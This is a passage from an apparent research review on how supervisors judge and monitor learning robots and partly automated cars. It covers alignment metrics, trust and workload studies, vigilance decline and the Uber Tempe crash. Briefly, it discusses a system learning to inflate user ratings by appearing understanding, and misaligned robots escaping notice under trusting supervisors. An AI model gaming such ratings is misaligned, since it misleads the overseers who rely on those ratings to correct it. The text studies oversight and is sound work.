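$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi_H)}{R(\xi^*)},$$

where $R(\xi^*)$ is the robot's reward for the best possible route and $R(\xi_H)$ is its reward for the person's route. If those are 50 and 40, the score is 0.8. The formula works only when the best reward is positive. In a task like the town search, where every reward is a cost, the best route might earn −2 and the person's −3. The formula would then give 1.5, a higher score than for a perfect demonstration.

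Sanneman and Shah (2023) later validated measures of this kind in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, as did Sanneman (2023) in the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*. The thesis reports an experiment with people and a factor analysis of four measures, which found two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person derives from a reward matches the robot's.

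Understanding a robot's priorities and predicting its actions are partly separate abilities. One supervisor may know that the car prioritizes clearance over speed but not foresee that it will stop behind a parked van until the other lane is empty. Another may have learned to expect the stop but think it happens because the car has failed to detect the gap. The second supervisor is less likely to take over needlessly at the van, but the first has a better chance of working out what the car will do somewhere new.

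A person can describe a robot's priorities perfectly and still dislike them, so a high score on any of the four tests in the 2021 proposal doesn't mean that the robot shares the person's goals. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the robot's reward with what the person wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this by having a person rank examples of behaviour and measuring how closely that ranking matches the reward function's.

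Explaining the robot's reward to the supervisor may help correct false beliefs. Sanneman ran a series of experiments on such explanations, varying the number of features and the number of other tasks people had to do. The results suggest a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information and keeping their workload down. Explanations that merge several features into one broader concept looked promising as a compromise, provided the concept suited the task and the user.

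*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on human-AI value alignment, describes only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment, one of them by Sanneman and Shah. It concludes that assessing alignment during continued interaction between people and machines is not well understood.

### What a teacher thinks the robot has learned

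Many learned policies have no readable list of features and weights. A simpler test is to ask the teacher which tasks the robot can now do, and then check the answer. Phaijit, Sammut and Johal (2023), in *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration*, had 30 people with no background in AI or robotics teach a virtual robot arm to sort objects, in nine combinations of shape and colour, into two bins. Light-coloured objects with edges belonged in one bin and everything else in the other. The robot learned a decision tree, a series of questions about an object that ends in a choice of bin.

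Participants wore a mixed-reality headset. One group saw only the robot and the objects. Another also saw the decision tree as it grew. A third saw a label on each object marking its combination as demonstrated, partly demonstrated or not demonstrated. After five demonstrations and again after ten, everyone answered yes or no to whether the robot would sort each of the nine combinations correctly.

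Comparing the answers with the robot's real ability gives four possible outcomes. Suppose the robot can sort six of the nine objects. The teacher answers yes to seven, and five of those are right. That makes five true positives, two false positives (the teacher overestimates the robot), one false negative (the teacher underestimates it) and one true negative. The researchers scored the answers with the F1 score, which leaves out true negatives:

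$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{10}{10 + 2 + 1} = 0.77.$$

A score of 0.77 happens to be the average for the group with no feedback.

| | No feedback | Decision tree | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's picture of the robot (F1) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Robot's sorting after nine demonstrations (F1) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Demonstrations needed to sort everything correctly | 14.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 |

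The group with no feedback did significantly worse than the other two on all three measures, and the tree and label groups did not differ significantly on any. Understanding better what the robot knew seems to have helped people choose what to teach next. The group with no feedback had to remember what they had already shown the robot, and redundant demonstrations are a common reason that teaching goes wrong.

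The size of the improvement in people's beliefs is harder to judge, because the robots with feedback were also easier to assess. After ten demonstrations, most of them could probably sort everything, so a teacher who answered yes every time would have had an F1 score close to 1. Even if a robot can sort only eight of nine objects, answering yes every time gives a score of 0.94. The robots without feedback still couldn't sort some objects, which made the same questions harder. Researchers could avoid this problem by having every group assess the same robots at the same stage of learning.

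The F1 score also treats both kinds of error alike. The teacher in the example would still have scored 0.77 with one false positive and two false negatives. The difference is crucial for oversight because, as Phaijit and colleagues point out, underestimating a robot leads to unnecessary demonstrations, while overestimating it can lead to mistakes and danger once it is in use. A study of supervisors should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately.

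Even the decision tree is a limited remedy. Before the briefing, some participants did not understand why a decision tree might leave out some attributes, even though this one described only nine kinds of object. Most policies that people supervise are neural networks, which have no such tree to display.

### When a high rating is a hazard

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine is, and misplaced when a supervisor relies on an untrustworthy machine. In a hypothetical example, 100 supervisors each oversee a different robot and report whether they think it shares their goals. An independent test then establishes whether it does.

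| | Robot shares the supervisor's goals | Robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rates it aligned | 68: light supervision is reasonable | 12: misplaced trust |
| Supervisor rates it misaligned | 12: needless corrections | 8: justified caution |

Of 100 supervisors, 80 rate their robot as aligned, and 80 of the 100 robots are aligned. Yet 24 supervisors are wrong, because 12 rate a misaligned robot as aligned and 12 rate an aligned robot as misaligned. Comparing the average rating with average performance would not reveal these errors, so researchers have to compare each person's rating with that person's robot.

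The 12 people who wrongly distrust their robots waste effort, and may resemble the people in Wang and colleagues' study who unnecessarily corrected a competent robot arm. The 12 who wrongly trust theirs are the greater danger, because they have little reason to watch closely. Suppose each misaligned robot attempts ten unwanted actions an hour, of which trusting supervisors miss seven and wary ones miss one. The 20 misaligned robots then complete 92 unwanted actions an hour, 84 of them under trusting supervisors.

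If the designer now adds a friendly voice that reassures the supervisor, and four of the eight wary supervisors change their minds, the share of robots rated aligned rises from 80% to 84%. The robots have not improved, and unwanted actions rise from 92 to 116 an hour. If the voice instead told supervisors accurately what the robot was pursuing, some of the 12 satisfied supervisors would become wary, which would lower ratings but improve oversight.

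Learning can make misplaced trust worse, because methods such as PVP treat errors that a satisfied supervisor misses as accepted behaviour. The town-search adviser avoids inferring too much from acceptance, but as a result it learns very little from the people who trust it most.

Hegemann and colleagues see a related risk in using their scale as a training signal, because a system may learn to raise its score by appearing understanding without being so. They recommend combining the scale with behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

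For a supervised robot, one such measure could be a prediction test like Phaijit and colleagues'. Before rating the car, the supervisor would see several situations and predict what it will do in each. Different goals must lead to different actions in these situations. On an empty road, a car that values cyclists' safety and one that values only time behave alike, and anyone can predict both. With a cyclist ahead and a narrow gap, the supervisor who rated the car that values only time as perfectly aligned would wrongly predict that it will wait.

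## Drivers' ratings of trust, workload and control in partly automated cars

Most driving automation on sale today is Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout and takes over when the car makes a mistake. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must be ready to take over. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Purdue University put drivers in simulators of such cars and compared their ratings with their behaviour. Drivers gave ratings after each short drive at Delft and during one longer drive at Purdue.

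### Turning meaningful human control into questions

A Level 2 driver is responsible for a car that does most of the driving. Meaningful human control is a philosophical standard for such arrangements. It requires that the system's behaviour respond to the reasons of the people concerned (tracking) and that responsibility for that behaviour be traceable to at least one person (tracing). A car that keeps pulling into gaps its driver considers too small fails the tracking condition.

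*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers experience this kind of control. The study started from properties that earlier researchers had derived from the two conditions. The driver and the car should have compatible representations of each other and their surroundings, the driver should have the ability and authority to control the outcome, and someone should be aware of being responsible. Drivers rated five statements based on these properties, such as that the car had understood their intentions, and one statement each about safety and trust, all on a scale from 1 to 10. The questionnaire left out workload, partly to limit the number of questions after each drive.

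### Two ways to share a steering wheel

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the university's student and research community. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel, but had no pedals. The car travelled at 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road and had to pass slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. Once in every automated drive, the automation steered towards a collision with a motorcycle without warning. Participants knew that the system was unfinished and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

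After practising, each person made one manual drive and eight automated drives of about 103 seconds. Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time and the driver feels the automation's pull. The other four used traded control, in which the automation's force drops to zero when the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force (0.2 newton metres) and returns gradually once the driver's force has stayed below that level for a second.

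Under shared control, people reacted sooner to the failure (by 1.33 standard deviations), kept a longer time to collision, and used less peak force than under traded control. They also took over more often, but the software counted takeovers differently in the two modes. Under shared control, it counted one each time the driver's force began to conflict with the automation's. Under traded control, it counted one each time the driver's force switched the automation off. One long correction could therefore count as several takeovers under shared control and one under traded control. The software also used different signals to detect a reaction in each mode, so definitions may explain part of the differences in both reaction time and number of takeovers.

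### Which ratings matched the driving

The researchers predicted 15 links between the ratings and the driving data.

| What the driver rated | Behaviour expected to match it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Having sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum force, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | Slower reactions went with higher ratings, the opposite of the prediction; no clear link with the rest |
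| Car understood the driver | Conflict between the two steering forces, takeovers | Less conflict went with higher ratings; no clear link with takeovers |
| Driver understood the car | Conflict, steering reversals | No clear link |
| Working together | Conflict, maximum force, steering reversals, takeovers | No clear link |
| Feeling responsible | Takeovers, distance from the automation's path | No clear link |

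Only one of the 15 predictions held. The software measured conflict by multiplying the opposing forces, so a driver pushing left with 1 newton metre against a pull of 0.5 to the right produced a conflict of 0.5. After a strict correction for 15 tests, the link between conflict and feeling understood remains significant (p = 0.001), but the reversed result for reaction time does not (p = 0.014).

The car followed a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so the rating of feeling understood shows how well the car's steering suited the driver. George and colleagues point out that a designer could make people feel understood just by tuning the steering forces. An engineer who used the rating to judge whether a car had learned its driver's wishes could conclude that its policy was well aligned when the steering was merely gentle.

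Drivers who feel in control may become complacent and watch less closely, which could explain the reaction-time result. George and colleagues doubt this, because drivers both rated their control higher and reacted faster under shared control. But their analysis adjusts for the control mode, so complacency could still explain differences between drives in the same mode. They also suggest that reacting late requires a bigger correction, which might make drivers feel more in control. Under either explanation, a driver who reports having plenty of control may be slow to catch an error.

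The number of takeovers had no clear link with any rating, although many learning methods treat fewer takeovers as a sign of better alignment. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest link. The comparison may also be too coarse, because each rating covers a whole drive, while people's written comments were often about particular moments, such as when the car returned to its lane too early or pulled against them.

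People rated shared control higher on their sense of control, understanding of the car, cooperation with it, safety and trust. The researchers had made no predictions about these ratings, so they treat the differences as exploratory. They also looked for unpredicted links between the seven ratings and nine driving measures. About three of these 63 tests would come out significant by chance. In one such link, people who strayed further from the automation's path reported more trust in it, which would be odd if straying were a sign of distrust.

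Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes, perhaps because the instructions made their duty clear. But a driver can feel responsible without being able to prevent a crash. George and colleagues warn that feeling in control doesn't prove that a driver has meaningful control, and they present their results as "preliminary evidence for the evaluation methodology", not as general findings about drivers.

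### Rating trust at traffic lights

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) at Purdue collected ratings during the drive for *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people, aged 19 to 31, followed a set route through a simulated city in a Level 3 car. They could switch the automation on or off at any time, and the researchers told them to pay attention and be ready to take over. Construction zones with moving workers sometimes forced the car into the left lane.

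The software paused the simulation at selected intersections when the car stopped at a red light or stop sign. Participants then rated their trust in the automation, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100, in steps of five. The automation could complete the whole route without errors, but participants did not know this.

The model divides the ratings by 100 and updates each state once a second:

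$$\begin{aligned}
T_{k+1} &= a_T T_k + b_T d_k + c_T,\\
R_{k+1} &= a_R R_k + b_R d_k + c_R,\\
W_{k+1} &= a_W W_k + b_W d_k + c_W.
\end{aligned}$$

$T$, $R$ and $W$ are trust, perceived risk and workload, and $d_k$ is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constant $a$ determines how slowly a state changes, $b$ is the effect of a construction zone, and $c$ raises or lowers the state by a fixed amount. The researchers fitted these constants separately for each driver. On average, construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. Perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest.

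The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if

$$T > \theta_T \quad\text{or}\quad R < \theta_R \quad\text{or}\quad W > \theta_W,$$

where each $\theta$ is a threshold fitted to that driver. The workload condition covers drivers who leave the car in control because they are busy.

In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), Jeevanandam and Jain replaced this rule with a small decision tree for each driver. One tree predicted that its driver would use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, so one favourable rating was no longer enough.

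The following example uses those two thresholds with invented constants. Trust starts at 0.70, with $a_T = 0.99$, $b_T = -0.003$ and $c_T = 0.007$. Risk starts at 0.20, with $a_R = 0.95$, $b_R = 0.015$ and $c_R = 0.01$. Workload stays too low to matter. One second after the car enters a construction zone,

$$T = 0.99(0.70) - 0.003 + 0.007 = 0.697,$$
$$R = 0.95(0.20) + 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.215.$$

Repeating the calculation gives:

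| Seconds in the zone | Trust | Perceived risk | Automation if either condition is enough | Automation if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | On | On |
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.215 | On | On |
| 8 | 0.677 | 0.301 | On | Off |
| 19 | 0.648 | 0.387 | Off | Off |

The driver takes over after eight seconds if they use the automation only when risk is low and trust is high, but after 19 seconds if either condition is enough. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the takeover time depends on the rule that connects ratings to behaviour as well as on the ratings.

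### How well the models predict reliance

The 2025 model correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off in more than 80% of seconds for 13 of the 16 drivers. For nine drivers, the typical error in all three ratings was at most 10 points out of 100. Nearly all predicted changes in reliance came from trust, perceived risk or both, and workload contributed for only one driver. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that watching the car without a second task may not have been demanding enough.

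These figures describe how well the model fits the data that the researchers used to build it. For three of the 13 drivers, no state crossed a threshold, so the model made the same prediction throughout. It was still right 90% of the time for one driver and 100% for the other two, so a high score can simply mean that a driver seldom changed anything.

In a stricter test, the researchers refitted the model to the first half of the data from each of the seven drivers it had fitted best, then used it to predict the second half. Accuracy averaged 71%, with four drivers above 80% and two below 50%. For one driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half after learning from seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving. Another driver had given the same workload rating throughout the first half, so the model could not learn how their workload changed.

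The 2026 paper reports data from 20 people and analyses 15 of them, although its main results table lists only 14. It excludes three people who never switched the automation on or off during the first part of the data, and two who crashed. The 20 probably include the original 16, because the three people excluded for not switching have the same participant numbers as the three with constant predictions in the 2025 paper. If so, the 2026 paper is a new analysis of mostly the same drivers, not an independent replication.

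The new method estimates a range for each state instead of a single value. It narrows the range using the driver's ratings and whether the automation is on, and refits the model if a new observation contradicts it. For 11 of the 14 listed drivers, at least 75% of later ratings were consistent with the estimated range, but ratings are more likely to be consistent with a wide range. The estimates for two drivers were consistent every time, yet they covered an average of 38% of the possible values for one driver and less than 1% for the other.

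Jeevanandam and Jain then used a model to predict whether each driver would be using the automation up to a minute later. The model's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability of use to a moment when the automation was on than to one when it was off. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | 15 seconds ahead | 60 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original model without new observations | 0.67 | 0.68 |
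| Particle filter, a standard method for tracking hidden states | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New method | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The new method has the highest average score, but scores varied widely between drivers. Strangely, predictions score better when made further ahead. One reason may be that the scored moments differ, since a prediction made 60 seconds ahead can't cover the first minute of the test. The original model's median score rises from 0.73 to 0.82 as the interval lengthens, even though its predictions stay the same.

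Neither paper compares its model with the simplest alternative, predicting that drivers will keep doing what they are doing now. In the 2025 model, the only input between ratings is whether the car is in a construction zone. A rule that some drivers take over a few seconds after entering one might work just as well, without reference to trust or risk. The papers therefore do not establish that changes in these feelings cause takeovers. If both papers number the drivers the same way, driver 1's reliance depended on trust and workload in the 2025 paper but on trust and risk in the 2026 paper. The feelings that seem to matter for a given driver may depend on the model and on which part of the drive it is trained on.

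### Asking during the drive or afterwards

One rating at the end of a drive can't show when trust fell or workload rose. In a 12-minute multitasking experiment, *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* compared ratings for every two minutes with one NASA-TLX score for each four-minute block. The average two-minute rating rose from 5.3 to 6.1 during the difficult middle block, then fell to 2.9 when the task became easier. The NASA-TLX scores for the three blocks were 57, 77 and 52. They show that the middle block was the hardest, but not that workload rose during it.

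Verwey and Veltman (1996), in *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, had 12 people drive a real car while doing extra visual or mental tasks, and found that ratings could detect periods of high workload as short as ten seconds.

*Mental effort and discomfort* found that people's ratings of a demanding task's total effort, given afterwards, depended on its average effort, its most intense moment and its end. The total of their ratings during the task did not predict what they remembered. A driver might therefore remember a trip as harder if a construction zone came at the end than if it came in the middle. However, *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) found that ratings made during and after a tracking task correlated significantly.

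Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, suggest that questionnaires given after a drive may miss differences in trust because memory fades. They analysed videos of 25 people in simulated near-collisions, one group with instructions for Level 2 automation and the other for Level 3. The groups' questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly, but the Level 2 group held their hands higher on the wheel (3.60 compared with 2.45 on a five-point scale), which the researchers interpret as lower trust.

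However, people in the Level 2 group were instructed to keep their hands on the wheel and people in the Level 3 group were not, so the difference may show only that people followed instructions. In the Level 3 group, people who held their hands higher also reported less distrust, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation. The study is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaires missed a real difference in trust.

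Asking for ratings during a drive can distract the driver, and a question about accident risk may make them think about accidents and take over sooner at the next construction zone. The Purdue researchers avoided distracting drivers by pausing the simulation when the car had already stopped. But a driver waiting at a red light may be calmer than one passing construction workers, so the ratings could miss the most stressful moments. The pause may also give the driver a rest that real traffic would not.

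The Purdue experiment cannot show whether answering questions changed drivers' behaviour, because every driver answered them. Researchers could test this by questioning a random half of the drivers only at the end, then comparing how often the two groups took over. Asking fewer questions would also help. Jeevanandam and Jain propose asking each driver only about the states that predict their reliance, so someone whose decisions depend on trust and risk would not have to rate workload.

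Another option is to let people choose when to answer. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 people an optional trust slider while they directed a simulated robot arm on a space station. The arm ran either a program that always put objects in the right place or one that was wrong half the time. The timing of ratings depended mainly on the robot's progress through the task, and much less on whether it succeeded or how much the person trusted it. This method reduces interruptions, but an unmoved slider could mean either that the person's trust hadn't changed or that they were too busy to report a change.

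### Applying the results to a car that is still learning

Neither car learned from its driver. The Delft car repeated the same kind of error however often people corrected it, and the Purdue car made no errors for drivers to correct. The Delft experiment is closer to the early training of a learning car, because people expected failures and had to catch them. Its drivers faced one planned failure every couple of minutes, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when errors become rare.

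The Purdue model predicts whether the automation is on, not whether the driver is watching it. Two drivers can both leave the car in control for a minute, one ready to take the wheel and the other looking at a shop window. Because the car made no errors, the experiment could not measure missed interventions or show whether high trust made drivers slower to notice a problem.

The results show why designers of learning methods should be careful about what they infer from takeovers. Peng and colleagues' PVP would treat each takeover in the Purdue experiment as evidence against the car's proposed action, although the car was driving correctly. Some drivers may have preferred a different route around the workers, but others may just have been nervous.

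A trainer may also take over or hold back for reasons the Purdue model doesn't include. For example, a trainer who trusts the car to get past a parked van might still take the wheel to show it a smoother way, while one who distrusts it might let it continue to find out whether it can recover. The model would get both cases wrong, because in it people with enough trust leave the automation on, and people without enough trust take over unless they perceive little risk or have a high workload.

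To describe the supervisor of a learning car, the trust equation would need at least one more term:

$$T_{k+1} = a_T T_k + b_T d_k + h_T e_k + c_T,$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the supervisor has just noticed an error and $h_T$ is its effect on trust, presumably negative. The word "noticed" is important, because an error that the supervisor misses does not lower their trust. If a car makes ten errors and an attentive supervisor notices all ten while a distracted one notices two, the distracted supervisor will tend to trust it more. Researchers could test this by planting errors like those in the Delft study and asking for ratings at stops, as in the Purdue study. They would also need to record which errors each person caught.

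## Watching for long periods and missing the rare error

Someone supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes may wait hours for a failure, unlike the drivers in the Delft simulator. People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces vigilance research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his laboratory version of the task, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported occasional double jumps. During a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly afterwards. The hour-long training sessions in the PVP study would include that period of steep decline.

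### Forty minutes in a simulated automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers also become less vigilant over time. Twenty-two young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated Level 2 car. They watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections, which the automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. They detected 30% fewer hazards by the end than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Their reactions also slowed, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful.

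In a follow-up, the same team varied how hard the watching was. Sixty licensed drivers, about 20 years old on average, travelled at 60 mph through fog for 40 minutes. A stopped car appeared every two seconds for half of them and every four seconds for the rest, and each car was visible for about a third of a second. The hazards were cars that stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. There were 64 hazards among the 1,200 cars in the two-second condition and 32 among the 600 in the four-second condition. For some drivers the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road, while for others the side was random.

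Hazard detection fell mainly between the first and second ten minutes. People also missed more hazards when the cars came faster or on an unpredictable side, but their ratings of workload and stress did not differ significantly between the easier and harder drives. The average NASA-TLX score was well above the midpoint, so people knew the job was demanding, but they may not have noticed that a harder drive made them miss more. The comparison is weak because each of the four groups had only 15 people and nobody tried more than one version of the drive.

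These drivers handed over their phones and watches before starting, so distraction by a device can't explain their misses. But the task differs from supervising a real car, because hazards came about once a minute, far more often than a good car errs, and a blink at the wrong moment could hide one completely. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in drivers. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, likewise call detection tasks unproven as a measure of vigilance in partially automated cars on real roads.

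The evidence is also mixed on whether automation makes the decrement worse. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) reports that it does. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study with EEG, found no overall decline in detection over time, only a slight slowing under automation that did not occur in manual driving. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, most people responded early to hazards when driving but tended to wait and react when supervising, a difference that would matter even if attention never declined.

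### Overload or boredom

Researchers have two main explanations for why detection gets worse the longer people watch. Under the overload account, watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. Under the underload account, watching is so monotonous that arousal falls and the mind wanders. If overload is to blame, extra work should make detection fall faster and designers should give supervisors less to do, whereas some extra work should help if the cause is underload.

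Greenlee's team interpreted its follow-up as evidence of overload. The results count against a simple underload account, which predicts more misses in the easier, duller drives. But almost any theory predicts that people will miss more when cars come twice as fast. The overload account also predicts that detection will fall more steeply over time in the harder drives. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but the differences in decline were not statistically significant.

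Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested the accounts by giving some participants an extra task. All 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of a simulated drive in a partially automated car. Of 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 crossed the centre line, and participants pressed the space bar when they saw one do so. One group had no other task. Another also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and had to look around for the answers.

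| Quarter of the hazards | Detected | Missed | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.03 seconds |
| Second | 96.6% | 3.4% | 1.05 seconds |
| Third | 93.4% | 6.6% | 1.12 seconds |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.11 seconds |

Across the three groups, detection fell by about five percentage points, which meant the share of hazards missed rose almost fivefold. People who answered general-knowledge questions detected the most hazards, 98.0% compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. They missed an average of 1.4 hazards over the whole drive, compared with 3.7 in the other groups. Their reactions still slowed, much as everyone else's did.

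Neither account predicts this pattern. If drivers were overloaded, the general-knowledge questions should have made them perform worse, but those questions helped. If drivers were bored, the questions about the drive should also have helped, but they made no difference. Mishler and Chen conclude that both overload and boredom play a part. In their view, either kind of question re-engages the driver, but a question about the road also takes up visual attention the driver needs to spot hazards.

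Another way to test why drivers miss more hazards over time is to compare their misses with their false alarms. Suppose a driver sees 2,000 cars, 100 of them hazards, and at first catches 95 hazards while wrongly reporting 57 safe cars. Later the driver catches only 85. If false alarms have dropped to about 12, the driver can still tell hazards from safe cars as well as before but has become more reluctant to press the button. If false alarms have risen to about 190, the driver has become worse at telling them apart. Researchers usually take reluctance as a sign of disengagement and poorer discrimination as a sign of depleted attention.

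Greenlee's follow-up and Mishler and Chen's experiment both found a growing reluctance to respond as well as a real loss of perception. The reluctance may have grown partly because hazards were about twice as common in the practice sessions as in the main drive, so people may have started out too ready to respond. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the people who answered general-knowledge questions had the same practice but became less reluctant than the others. Hemmerich and colleagues report that researchers still disagree, with some attributing much of the decrement to reluctance rather than a real loss of perception.

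Other work also supports a mixture of explanations. A study from Munich, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, and a review by McWilliams and Ward (2021), *Underload on the Road*, both emphasise monotony. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports 2025 experiments in which people spent about 12 minutes tracking a target in a driving task while responding to other targets. The results support overload, underload and a third explanation, that attention moves to whatever seems more worthwhile at the time.

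Short, unrelated questions are therefore a promising way to keep a supervisor alert, as long as they don't require looking away from the task. But Mishler and Chen never asked a question during a hazard, so their experiment does not show what happens when the car errs while the driver is thinking of an answer. The questions also had no significant effect on NASA-TLX ratings, so a study that measured only workload would have missed their benefit. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a 2024 EEG study, tested another remedy that gives the driver more to process.

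### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

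The operator's job was to watch the road and the car, hold her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB found no sign that she was tired.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and a camera inside it showed that she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. At 45 mph, its maximum test speed, the car would travel a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not.

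The car's sensors detected the pedestrian before the operator did. The table combines the car's data with the video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle but predicts no collision | Looking down |
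| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

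Uber's engineers made the software suppress braking for one second so that false alarms wouldn't cause needless hard stops. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the second began. After that, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

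The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named as the probable cause the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

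### Who watched the operator

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, reasoning that the new tablet made recording easier, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She also no longer had a companion who might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone.

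Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It usually checked only after someone had reported a possible problem, so those 18 cases are weak evidence of how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In late 2017 she had received a performance award, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative rather than on how well she watched the road.

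The NTSB attributed the Tempe operator's distraction to automation complacency, which means watching a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. This differs from the vigilance decrement. Greenlee's participants missed more hazards as time went on even though they had no phones, whereas the operator put her phone within view before she set off. Complacency is plausible, since a driver could hardly look down for 26 seconds in an ordinary car, but one crash can't show how much she trusted the automation. She may have been bored or willing to break the rules.

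After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera would probably have caught the Tempe operator on her first lap. It would help less with an operator who keeps looking at the road but has stopped paying attention to it. Greenlee told Rice University (2019) that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that the research shows they do not.

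The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety agency require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that the agency evaluate whether the companies monitor their operators adequately. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting permission to test. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and told Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

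### Why a better policy is harder to watch

People are more likely to miss rare events than common ones, even when they have not been watching for long. Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) showed in *Safety in numbers* that people's detection of a target vehicle in simulated driving depends on how common it is. In another experiment, people watched short dashcam clips and reported whether they saw a hazard. The share of hazards they missed was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained one as when half did. Briefing them beforehand did not solve the problem.

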